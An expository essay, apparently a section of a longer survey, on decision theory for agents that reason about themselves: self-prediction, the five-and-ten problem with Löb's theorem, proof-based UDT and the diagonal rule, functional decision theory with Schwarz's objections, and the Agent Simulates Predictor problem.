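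Rabinowicz replied that being willing to do two things together doesn't imply being willing to do one of them separately. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate if he might not change lanes. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answered that a deliberating agent controls both the bet and the act, so it has no such doubt, and that an agent that considers the bet separately is no longer deliberating about the act. He added that he considered probabilities for one's own options useless in deliberation, but not incoherent in themselves.

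This answer supports the view that bets can't measure such probabilities, but it gives less reason to think the probabilities don't exist. A thermometer that heats the water it measures gives a poor reading, but the water still had a temperature beforehand.

In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects the thesis. In one of his examples, a traveller is choosing between Italy and Iraq and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either. In another example, someone forms probabilities about what an unidentified agent will do and then learns that she is the agent. It would be odd for her probabilities to vanish then, especially since people usually have more evidence about their own choices than onlookers do.

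The dispute matters for EDT, which calculates probabilities conditional on acts. Rabinowicz thinks that an agent can have these without having probabilities for the acts themselves, but some combinations of conditional probabilities imply probabilities for the acts, even if the agent did not intend to assign any. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem assigns a full box a probability of 99% conditional on one-boxing and 1% conditional on two-boxing. Suppose it also assigns one-boxing a probability of 99% conditional on a full box and 1% conditional on an empty one. Let *a* be the probability of one-boxing and *f* the probability of a full box. Then *f* = 0.01 + 0.98*a* and *a* = 0.01 + 0.98*f*, and the only solution is *a* = *f* = ½.

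Some theories of deliberation use an agent's probabilities for its own acts. In James Joyce's account, the agent revises these probabilities step by step. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, studies a similar process in Newcomb's problem. The agent follows EDT and becomes more confident that it will two-box whenever two-boxing looks better, and less confident whenever one-boxing does. As it learns about its own beliefs and desires, its choice gives it less and less further evidence about the box. If the choice eventually gives no further evidence, the agent becomes certain that it will two-box. This result may not hold if the agent believes the predictor knows something about how the agent decides that the agent can't discover.

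Even Joyce agrees with Levi that an agent should never reason "I will probably do this, so I should". Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think much of the dispute is about words. Deliberation takes time, and an agent's expectation about its choice may be suspended during that time, as the route is when a navigation system recalculates. A faster agent would have a shorter gap, but they also identify a deeper reason for the gap, which speed would not remove. Suppose the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether he will have toast today, and also whether he expects to order it. While the guest is deciding, the second question only repeats the first. His phone might predict his order, but only the guest takes responsibility for it.

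The time bound limits any program that tries to forecast every choice quickly, whether the agent or someone else runs it. Spohn and Levi's thesis does not limit onlookers, and Levi also allows people to predict their own later choices. The two results also differ in easy cases. The bound allows an agent whose code is "return one box" to read that code and know its choice at once, but on Levi's view, an agent that is certain of its choice has no other option left to consider. In programs that choose by searching for proofs, such certainty can affect the choice itself, and to prevent this, some of them act contrary to any proof about what they will do.

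## The five-and-ten problem: an agent that chooses by proving theorems

An agent that cannot run itself to the end may still be able to prove something useful about itself. To compare its options, it only needs to prove, for each action, a statement of the form "if I take this action, I get that outcome". It doesn't have to prove which action it will take. A *proof-based agent* is a program that searches for proofs of such statements and uses them to choose an action. One of the simplest tests is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and some proof-based agents take the $5.

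### A definition of the best policy

Soares and Fallenstein describe a proof-based version of UDT. The procedure starts with the agent's code, the code of the environment (the program that calculates what the agent gets), a list of policies, and a list of possible outcomes sorted from best to worst. It then takes these steps:

1. Start with the best outcome.
2. Go through the policies in order. For each one, check whether PA proves that if the agent's program returns this policy, the environment returns this outcome.
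3. Return the first policy that has such a proof. If none does, move to the next-best outcome and repeat step 2.
4. If the outcomes run out, return the first policy on the list.

In a version of the blackmail case, the possible outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. The search begins with losing nothing. PA does not prove that paying leads to this outcome, because the researcher would foresee the payment and release the virus. PA proves that refusing leads to it, because the researcher's forecast depends on the same program, so he would foresee the refusal and hold the virus back. The procedure therefore returns "refuse".

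The agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because any proof about the outcome has to establish what each copy in the environment does, even if the copy is written in another programming language.

The procedure has to know when a statement has no proof, and no ordinary program can always determine this. Soares and Fallenstein therefore assume a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will stop. They accept this because they want to define the best policy, not to write a practical program.

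A more serious difficulty comes from the meaning of "if" in logic, where "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true. A *spurious proof* is a valid proof that an action leads to some outcome, when that statement is true only because the agent never takes the action.

### How a spurious proof makes itself true

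In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the *five-and-ten problem* to show what can go wrong when an agent chooses by proving theorems. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it receives the value of the bill it takes. It knows its own code and the environment's code. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

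Surprisingly, the agent always finds such a proof if it searches for long enough. This follows from *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem says that for any statement P, if PA proves "if PA proves P, then P is true", then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P is true" only when it also proves P. This is surprising because PA is sound, so the implication is true for every P. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent theory like PA cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose PA proves the implication for some P, and add "P is false" to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that PA does not prove P. This amounts to proving its own consistency, since adding "P is false" produces a contradiction only if PA proves P. The enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, so PA proves P.

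In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument then runs:

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent's search finds a proof in which the $5 bill yields more, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if PA proves P, then P is true. Steps 1 to 3 use only the code of the agent and the environment, so PA can prove this too.
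5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid and P is true, so the agent cannot find a mistake by thinking longer. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people can also make absurd predictions about actions they know they won't take. Someone who is certain to take the $10 might think "I'd have to be blind to take the $5". This does no harm because they still take the $10, whereas the agent's absurd prediction is about the better option.

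### Which search orders fail

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the objection that such an agent isn't really trying to maximise anything, because its programmer told it to look for one arbitrary statement. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheat slightly in their example by making the $10 the default and the $5 the response to a proof. A less artificial agent would look for proofs about both bills and take whichever one the proofs favour. Whether that agent fails depends on its search order.

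Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out exactly when a proof-based agent fails. For each action, his agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and uses an oracle to check whether PA proves that the action yields that payoff. It records the first provable payoff for each action, then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

Suppose the first value the agent tries is $0 for the $10 bill and $5 for the $5 bill. If PA proved that the agent does not take the $10, PA would also prove that the $10 bill yields $0. The agent would then record $0 for the $10 bill and $5 for the $5 bill, and take the $5. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, then the agent does not take it". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent does not take the $10, so the agent takes the $5.

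Benson-Tilsen proves a general theorem which implies that, ties aside, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 bill is below both $5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5 bill. If the two first payoffs are equal, the agent's tie-breaking rule can determine which bill it takes. The failure also requires PA to be able to prove facts about the search order, because the argument must get from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds that proof before a conflicting one".

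An agent could look at short proofs first. In the basic problem it would then take the $10, because the proof that each bill yields its face value is only a few lines long. But Demski and Garrabrant explain that spurious proofs can also be short, and do not get much longer when the environment is harder to analyse. If we rewrite the environment as an equivalent but more complicated program, the shortest proof may be spurious.

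Someone else might also control the order. The post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. It describes an agent that accepts proofs from outside. If the agent receives a valid proof that some action is best, it takes that action. Otherwise, it solves the problem itself. Checking the proofs does not protect the agent, because a malicious proof searcher can give it one that is valid but spurious.

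### Starting with the best outcome

Soares and Fallenstein's procedure avoids the trap because it starts with the best outcome. In the five-and-ten problem, it first checks whether taking either bill yields $10. PA proves that taking the $5 bill yields $5, so a proof that taking it yields $10 would imply that the agent doesn't take it. If the agent acted on such a proof, it would take the $5 bill, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, the agent never acts on a spurious proof. It finds the genuine proof that taking the $10 bill yields $10, and never checks whether taking that bill yields $0.

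Soares and Fallenstein credit this argument to Benson-Tilsen and base it on the consistency of PA. For an agent with an oracle, the soundness of PA is the safer assumption. The oracle's answers may not be verifiable in PA, so PA could prove a false statement about the agent and still be consistent.

Benson-Tilsen also proves a converse for his own agent. If the programmer knows only the actions and the possible payoffs, starting with the highest possible payoff for every action is the only search order that guarantees the best action however the payoffs are assigned to the actions.

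An agent that searches only proofs up to a certain length still avoids the trap, because it gets any outcome it acts on. But it can miss the best action. If the shortest genuine proof about the $10 bill is too long, the agent next checks which bill yields $5, finds a proof for the $5 bill, and takes it. Even with an oracle, the procedure finds only the best outcome that PA can prove. It may find nothing useful if the environment is random or contains other programs searching for proofs about the agent.

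### The diagonal rule

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, proposed a repair that doesn't depend on the search order. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that the agent will not take some action. If PA does, the agent immediately takes that action. This *diagonal rule* is also called "playing chicken with the universe". It uses the same trick as the program D, which ran a predictor on its own code and did the opposite of what was predicted.

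In the five-and-ten problem, PA easily proves that taking the $10 bill yields $10. If it also proved that taking the $10 bill yields $0, it would prove that the agent does not take the $10, and the rule would then make the agent take it. So "if PA proves P, then P is true" no longer follows from the agent's code, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. If PA is sound, the agent never uses the rule.

Vladimir Slepnev, who developed the idea with Nesov, applied it to Newcomb's problem in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The environment is a short program that runs the agent twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to find out which boxes it takes. From this code alone, PA proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, and it proves no other payoffs. If it also proved that one-boxing yields $42, the two results for one-boxing would imply that the agent does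 not one-box, but the diagonal rule would then make it one-box. The agent therefore compares the two correct payoffs and takes one box. The post originally said that a spurious proof would make the theory inconsistent, but Slepnev changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction.

Without an oracle, the agent has to limit the length of the proofs it checks. Suppose it considers proofs of up to 1,000,000 lines about payoffs, and the genuine proof about the $10 bill has 1,000 lines. A spurious proof that the bill yields $0 could be as long as 1,000,000 lines. Combined with the genuine proof, it gives a proof, slightly over 1,001,000 lines long, that the agent does not take the $10. The diagonal check must cover proofs at least that long, so its limit has to be higher than the one for the payoff search. A programmer who doesn't know how long the genuine proofs are can't be sure that either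 limit is high enough. Slepnev called the limit in an earlier version a "magic constant" because nothing in the environment's code determines it.

Benson-Tilsen finds the diagonal rule unsatisfying because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. He also thinks it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is dangerous if the agent's axioms include a false assumption. An agent that relied on a wrong description of its own hardware might prove that it will not drive off a bridge, and the rule would then make it drive off.

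### Uncertainty and random exploration

No real agent is certain about its hardware, but Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this uncertainty often doesn't solve the problem. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%. Second, an agent that would take the right-hand of two paths only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits may expect disaster on the right, because it imagines itself there with damaged circuits. It then always goes left, for a reason unrelated to the path.

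An agent could instead occasionally try each action and learn what happens. This method, *epsilon-exploration*, works only if the agent cannot predict when it is about to explore. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats it as the logical-inductor counterpart of the diagonal rule. *Logical inductors* are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities over time.

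Exploration shows what happens when an agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action regularly. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's code. A rare, random theft might go unforeseen or unpunished, so exploration would suggest that stealing is profitable. But the interviewer would not hire an applicant whose code made it steal regularly.

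A related difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent normally takes both boxes but occasionally, at random, takes only one, while the predictor's simulation randomises separately. When the agent takes one box, the simulation has usually taken both, so the agent finds the box empty and learns that one-boxing yields nothing. In the discussion of his post, Slepnev objected on similar grounds that the copies would have to randomise together, which he considered unrealistic.

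### What if a fixed program had a different output?

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's own choice can falsify a spurious proof about what it won't do. This protection disappears when a procedure evaluates another program's options. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", in an environment where "High" is worth 3, "Medium" is worth 2 and "Low" is worth 1. When their procedure is used to find the program's best output, PA proves that the program never outputs "Medium", and therefore that if it outputs "Medium", it gets 3. If "Medium" comes before "High" on the list of outputs, the procedure returns "Medium". No contradiction follows, because the program outputs "Low" whatever the procedure returns.

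We can easily see that "High" would have given the highest payoff, and the procedure was supposed to capture that kind of judgement. Its failure to do so matters even though one could argue that this program has no options, and Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent. The procedure fails because logical implication is a poor substitute for a *logical counterfactual*, an account of what would follow if a fixed program gave an output that it does not in fact give. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* uses the term *counterpossible* for counterfactuals whose premise is logically impossible.

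We can usually evaluate an ordinary counterfactual, such as "if the match had been struck, it would have lit", by imagining a world that differs in some event. But a deterministic program has the same output in every consistent world, just as 2 + 2 is always 4. If we assume that the program outputs something else, we can use classical logic to derive any statement from that assumption and the program's code.

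We could avoid the contradiction by treating the agent as a gap in the environment and calculating the payoff for each program we could put there. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives correct payoffs. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* discusses a similar repair, in which the part of the agent that searches for proofs does not know the agent's code. The drawback is a strict boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. An agent that doesn't connect its choice with its code cannot deduce that a predictor elsewhere is running the same code. Demski and Garrabrant think the right answers look obvious to us because we describe a decision problem as an environment with a place for an agent, which already assumes this boundary.

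Another idea is to use proof length to separate genuine consequences from spurious ones. A reader of Slepnev's post suggested calling "if P then Q" silly if the easiest way to prove it is to disprove P or prove Q. Slepnev replied that someone could tamper with the formal theory to make some proofs longer than others. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against a similar conjecture by Garrabrant, using an example with two actions. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that it yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

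Since PA is consistent, it seems that action 1 would pay 10. Yet PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. If the agent takes action 1, PA must have proved that doing so yields 10, which means proving "if the agent takes action 1, PA is consistent". PA would also prove that the agent takes action 1, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA would then be inconsistent and the action would pay 0. This derivation doesn't rely on a proof that the agent avoids action 1. PA has no such proof, because it would imply that action 1 yields 10, and the agent would then take it. So ruling out proofs that work by disproving the supposition doesn't exclude every misleading implication.

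Changing the logic is a more radical option. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to an agent's ability to form statements about its own beliefs, combined with three conditions on those beliefs. The agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs by simple inference, believes that it holds each of its beliefs, and believes every theorem of its logic. Many standard models of knowledge and belief satisfy all three conditions and become inconsistent once they allow such statements. The paper offers two logics that avoid this. They do not help an agent that searches for PA proofs, because provability in PA satisfies the three conditions. An agent that used one of the new logics would also still need an account of what an untaken action would yield.

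### Changing the output of the decision function

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, uses logical counterfactuals directly. A follower of FDT treats the decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. A change in the output changes everything that depends on the function, whereas a change in one physical act does not. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on it. A predictor with an imperfect model of the agent still depends on the function, but less strongly.

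In their smoking case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, fatal cancer. Smoking itself is harmless and is worth $1,000 to the agent, while avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. The lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision function, so the probability of cancer is the same whichever output the agent imagines, and smoking is better by $1,000. In Newcomb's problem the forecast changes with the output, so one-boxing is better.

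Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with an argument that a follower of CDT can accept. A CDT agent would commit to one-boxing before the forecast, but it would refuse to commit to not smoking, even before the cancer had spread, because the commitment would not improve its health.

Applying FDT requires knowing what depends on the function. Soares and Fallenstein suggest a diagram like those used for CDT, with a node for the agent's algorithm, but they don't know how to construct one from a detailed physical description of the world. The agent would have to recognise its algorithm even if someone had disguised the code. It would also have to handle an opponent that copies its choice 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite, or one that forecasts the choice from a rough model without referring to the algorithm.

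### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the paper on FDT for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks why the agent should suppose something mathematically false when it could suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem". This claim is contingent, since agents of that kind are possible. He says Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent is certain it follows FDT, and keep this certainty fixed under every supposition, without explaining why.

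Schwarz's alternative works well in Newcomb's problem. If the agent had been a one-boxer, the predictor would have studied a one-boxer and probably filled the box. The alternative's implications are less clear when two copies of a program play a Prisoner's Dilemma. If one copy supposes that it is the cooperating kind, that alone doesn't change the other copy, whereas a different output of their shared function changes both. An agent that knows its own code can also refute "I am the kind of agent who takes one box" if its code makes it take both. Schwarz's proposal therefore requires the agent to set aside some of what it knows about itself, and he asks why FDT doesn't do the same.

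His other objections concern how to reason from a mathematical falsehood:

- When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept every consequence, including contradictions. If an agent treated "FDT recommends two-boxing" in the same way and it was false, the opaque box would be empty, would contain a million and would contain a round square.
- An agent that remained certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic refutes would no longer have coherent probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow a theorem from Joyce that requires coherence.
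- If FDT gave a different answer in one problem, it is unclear whether its answers to other problems would stay the same. If they could change, an agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act somewhere else.

Schwarz also argues that FDT gives bad recommendations because it evaluates a choice by supposing that everyone who follows the theory would make it in the same situation. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he should have children, and he ends up worse off than a follower of CDT. A commenter replied that the father's choice was different because the father's own existence did not depend on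 it in the same way. Schwarz answered that the son only needs *reason to believe* that the choices were the same, and asked to see FDT properly applied to the case, but the dispute can't be settled without rules for applying the theory.

Another commenter proposed a case that is harder for CDT. Three identical autopilots control a plane by majority vote. One autopilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which would mean something has failed and the plane should land at the nearest airport. If each autopilot considers only the effects of its own vote, it votes to land, so the plane diverts even when nothing is wrong. Schwarz thought better engineering would avoid this. But he found a version with three human pilots perplexing, because CDT seems to tell them to divert while intuitively they should continue. He conceded that such a case would be relatively easy to set up.

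Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they don't say how to calculate what would follow from a different output. Soares and Fallenstein, like Benson-Tilsen, hope that a theory of *logical uncertainty* will help, meaning uncertainty about facts that computation alone can settle, such as the output of a program whose code one knows. Someone who hasn't added 6288 and 1048 can consider several possible totals without believing a contradiction, and an agent that hasn't finished deliberating can consider several possible outputs in the same way. But this works only while the agent doesn't know its output, and an agent with enough computing power may work that out before it has finished deliberating.

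## Agent Simulates Predictor: the agent computes more than the predictor

Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor did. The predictor has much less power and cannot run the agent, but it understands how the agent makes decisions and reasons correctly about it. An agent that follows proof-based UDT takes both boxes here and gets $1,000, while a program that simply returns "one box" gets $1,000,000.

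Gary Drescher, who also formulated an early version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, proposed ASP in April 2010. Slepnev published it on LessWrong in May 2011 with a formal model. Drescher credited Wei Dai and others, who had already discussed Prisoner's Dilemmas with a similar difficulty.

A contributor to *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, a later discussion on LessWrong, traces ASP to a bargaining game instead. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither receives anything. One player is a human and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely. The human reasons that the agent will foresee whatever he writes, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this, and the best it can do is write 1. To win $9, the human only needs to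 understand in general terms how the agent will respond, without simulating it.

### How the agent loses the million

In ASP, the predictor benefits from no such bargain, but it has the same general understanding of the agent. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and finds out whether the opaque box is full.
2. Whatever the answer is, the agent is now certain of it, and it stays certain whichever action it considers.
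3. Two-boxing therefore yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, and the agent takes both boxes.
4. The predictor can't carry out the agent's calculation, but it can see that steps 1 to 3 lead to two-boxing whether the box is full or empty. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
5. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

Neither the agent nor the predictor miscalculates. Steps 2 and 4 are consistent, even though step 2 treats the forecast as fixed and step 4 makes it depend on the agent. The forecast depends on the agent's code, so a different program might have found a full box. Given the code that the agent actually has, the forecast is as fixed as the sum of two numbers. Drescher concluded that the agent would do better with a different decision theory, provided that it one-boxes here *and* the predictor can deduce that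 it does.

None of the standard rules leads the agent to one-box. CDT recommends two-boxing, and the argument that the agent might be the predictor's simulation doesn't apply, because this predictor never runs the agent. EDT also recommends two-boxing, as it does with transparent boxes, because the agent already knows what is in the box. Proof-based UDT fails too, because once PA proves that the box is empty, it proves that one-boxing yields nothing.

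Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) calls the weak predictor "defenseless" because it can't prevent the agent from predicting it. To compare two actions, the agent must be able to associate a different forecast with each, but when it can derive the forecast outright, it associates the same one with both.

### How a small predictor can be right about a larger program

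A short proof can establish the output of a long computation, and Slepnev's model shows how the predictor finds such a proof. The agent examines all proofs up to a length *M* and takes the action for which it has proved the highest payoff. The predictor examines all proofs up to a much smaller length *N* and fills the box according to what it proves about the agent. Unlike the agent, the predictor also has an axiom stating that the agent's formal theory is consistent.

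Let *X* be the amount in the opaque box. The predictor can reason about the agent without knowing *X*:

1. The agent's limit is high enough to include a step-by-step record of the predictor's run. The agent will therefore prove that the box contains *X*.
2. It will also prove that one-boxing yields *X* and two-boxing yields *X* + $1,000.
3. Suppose it nevertheless takes one box. It must then have proved that one-boxing yields at least *X* + $1,000. Together with step 2, this implies that it does not take one box.
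4. But if it takes one box, its theory can also prove that it does, from the record of its run. Its theory would then be inconsistent, which the predictor's extra axiom rules out.
5. The agent therefore takes both boxes.

This argument hardly gets longer when *M* increases, since a few symbols can express an enormous number. But to simulate the predictor, the agent needs a proof long enough to record all of the predictor's work. If the predictor checks every string of 100 characters from an alphabet of 50, that means about 10¹⁷⁰ strings, more than any physical computer could check. The model is still useful because it makes the reasoning exact, and a predictor that searched for proofs more cleverly would take far less computation to simulate.

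The predictor can skip most of the work because the agent is so powerful. In step 1, the predictor relies on the agent being able to finish simulating it. If the agent might run out of computation steps first, the predictor couldn't draw this conclusion so easily. Game theorists have found other cases in which easier computation leaves a player worse off, because the other players know about it and respond.

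### LaVictoire's two models

Patrick LaVictoire later gave two models that differ only in the formal theory and computing power assigned to the agent and the predictor. In both, the predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes or that it two-boxes, and acts on the first one it finds. If it finds neither, it leaves the box empty. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. If it finds none, it takes both boxes.

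| | Predictor searches | Agent searches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | PA, without a limit | ZFC, up to length *N* | agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | ZFC, up to length *N* | PA, without a limit | agent two-boxes and gets $1,000 |

Both results depend on a lemma about programs that have two possible outputs and are certain to stop within a known number of steps. For any such program, ZFC has a short proof that the program returns a given output *if and only if* PA proves that it does. The proof has two halves:

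- If PA proves that the program returns the output, then it does, because ZFC proves that PA is sound.
- If the program returns the output, then PA proves that it does, because the record of the run can be turned into a PA proof. This PA proof may be immensely long, but ZFC only has to show that it exists.

In the first model, the agent's search has a limit, so the lemma applies to the agent.

1. By the lemma, PA proves whatever the agent in fact does, and it doesn't prove the opposite. The predictor's forecast is therefore correct. ZFC has a short proof of this, so it also has short proofs that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and that two-boxing yields $1,000.
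2. The agent starts by looking for a way to get $1,001,000. If it found a proof that two-boxing yields this amount, it would take both boxes. From the record of the run, ZFC would then prove that the agent two-boxes, and hence that it gets both $1,001,000 and $1,000. If ZFC is consistent, there is no such proof. The same reasoning excludes a proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000.
3. The agent then looks for a way to get $1,000,000. It can't find a proof that two-boxing yields this amount, for the same reason, but it finds the proof about one-boxing from step 1, as long as *N* is large enough. It takes one box.
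4. The record of the agent's run gives a PA proof that it one-boxes. The predictor finds a proof of this and fills the box.

This agent knows that the forecast is right without knowing what it is. If it could prove within its limit that the box was full, it could also prove that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, which step 2 excludes.

In the second model, the agent needs a halting oracle because its search through PA has no limit. The predictor's search is limited, and the lemma now applies to the predictor.

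1. Whether the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, PA proves that it does so.
2. Suppose the box is full. PA then proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, the first amount that the agent looks for. The agent could take one box at this stage only if PA proved that one-boxing yields $1,001,000. But the agent would then get $1,000,000, so PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, the agent takes both boxes.
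3. Suppose the box is empty. No action yields $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, so the agent can't act on a proof that one does, again because PA is sound. When it looks for $1,000, PA proves that two-boxing yields it. One-boxing yields nothing, so the agent takes both boxes.
4. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it can reproduce steps 1 to 3 in a short proof. If *N* is large enough, the predictor finds a proof that the agent two-boxes and leaves the box empty.

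Steps 2 and 3 cover both possible contents, so the predictor can forecast the agent's choice without first working out its own action. This avoids the regress in which each side would have to finish simulating the other.

LaVictoire extended the results in *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, a post that credits the original idea to Jessica Taylor. Both sides now have oracles. One searches for proofs in ZFC using a halting oracle. The other uses PA plus every true statement of the form "all numbers have property P", where a program can check P for any given number. "PA is consistent" is one of these added axioms, since it says that no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction. Searching for proofs from all these axioms requires an oracle more powerful than a halting oracle. As before, the agent one-boxes if it has ZFC and the weaker oracle, and two-boxes if it has the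 extended PA and the stronger one. The post also mentions a finite version in which both sides have limits, one much higher than the other, so the difficulty doesn't depend on hypothetical oracles.

### What the losing agent cannot prove

Because the two models also exchange the axioms, they do not show that computing power alone harms the agent. The winning agent can prove that the predictor's theory is sound. The losing agent uses PA, which cannot prove that the predictor's theory, ZFC, is consistent, so it has no proof that the predictor is reliable. As far as it can prove, the predictor may have derived its forecast from contradictory axioms, and the forecast would then be no evidence of what the agent will do. Arguably, an agent in this position is right to take both boxes.

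It is still worrying that the box is empty because of the procedure that leads the agent to compare its options as it does. The comparison itself looks proper. PA proves that one-boxing yields $0 and doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000. If PA proved both, we could blame a spurious proof, and if it proved neither, we could say that the agent lacked information.

Giving the agent an axiom that the predictor's theory is consistent does not solve the problem, because the predictor's argument requires the predictor to trust the agent's theory, and two consistent theories cannot prove each other consistent. Suppose theories S and T each prove the other consistent. If S were inconsistent, T could prove this by checking the contradiction. T also proves that S is consistent, so T would be inconsistent too. Therefore, if T is consistent, so is S. S can prove this implication and also proves that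 T is consistent, so S proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S is then inconsistent, and the same argument applies to T.

At least one side must therefore do without such a guarantee. If the predictor lacks it, the predictor can no longer rule out that the agent one-boxes because of a false proof. Its argument that the agent two-boxes then fails, and unless it finds another proof about the agent, it leaves the box empty by default. The agent therefore does not get the million even with better axioms as well as more computing power.

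An agent that could prove both what the forecast was and that it was correct could prove what it was going to do before it had chosen, which is the situation that leads to spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. In each of LaVictoire's two models, the agent can prove only one of these things, the forecast's correctness in the first and its content in the second.

### Calculating what is in the box instead of seeing it

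An agent in ASP knows what is in the opaque box before it chooses, as it would if the box were transparent. We can try to describe its policy in the same way, by what it would do after deriving each possible content:

| After deriving "full" | After deriving "empty" | Which forecast would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| takes one | takes one | one-boxing |
| takes one | takes both | either |
| takes both | takes one | neither |
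| takes both | takes both | two-boxing |

Drescher's statement of the problem does not settle what happens in the middle two rows. In the second row, either forecast would make itself true, so the outcome depends on how the predictor searches for proofs. Suppose it fills the box exactly when it can prove that the agent one-boxes. A proof of one-boxing would then lead it to fill the box, and this agent one-boxes when the box is full. If the predictor's theory can prove this, then by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent one-boxes. A predictor with a limited search should reach the same result if its limit is high enough.

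In the third row, the agent does the opposite of what the predictor forecasts, like Scriven's avoider. A sound predictor finds no proof of what this agent will do, so it leaves the box empty by default, and the agent takes only the empty box. If we suppose instead that the predictor fills the box for such agents with probability *y*, the agent averages *y* × $1,001,000, which exceeds $1,000,000 only if *y* is greater than 1000/1001. On any other assumption, no policy does better than always taking one box, whatever the agent derives.

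UDT handles transparent boxes by not updating on what the agent sees. This doesn't help in ASP, where the agent sees nothing and deduces the contents from the code of two programs, which it can do before observing anything. A proof-based agent that ignores all its observations still uses everything that PA proves.

The table also treats "full" and "empty" as two inputs the agent might receive. This works with transparent boxes, because a simulating predictor can show its copy of the agent a full box even if the real box will be empty. In ASP both programs are fixed, so a sound theory can derive only one of the two contents. To say what the agent would do after deriving the other, we would have to reason about a logical impossibility, which requires the logical counterfactuals that proof-based agents lack.

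Defenders of CDT can argue here, as with transparent boxes, that the agent gains nothing by leaving the $1,000. Advocates of one-boxing again have to argue from the position of someone who can still choose the agent's program.

### Is the problem fair?

No decision theory does well in every conceivable problem. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a problem that punishes every agent except those who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Blaming a theory for failing there would be pointless. They regard Newcomb's problem as fair because its predictor responds only to the agent's choice.

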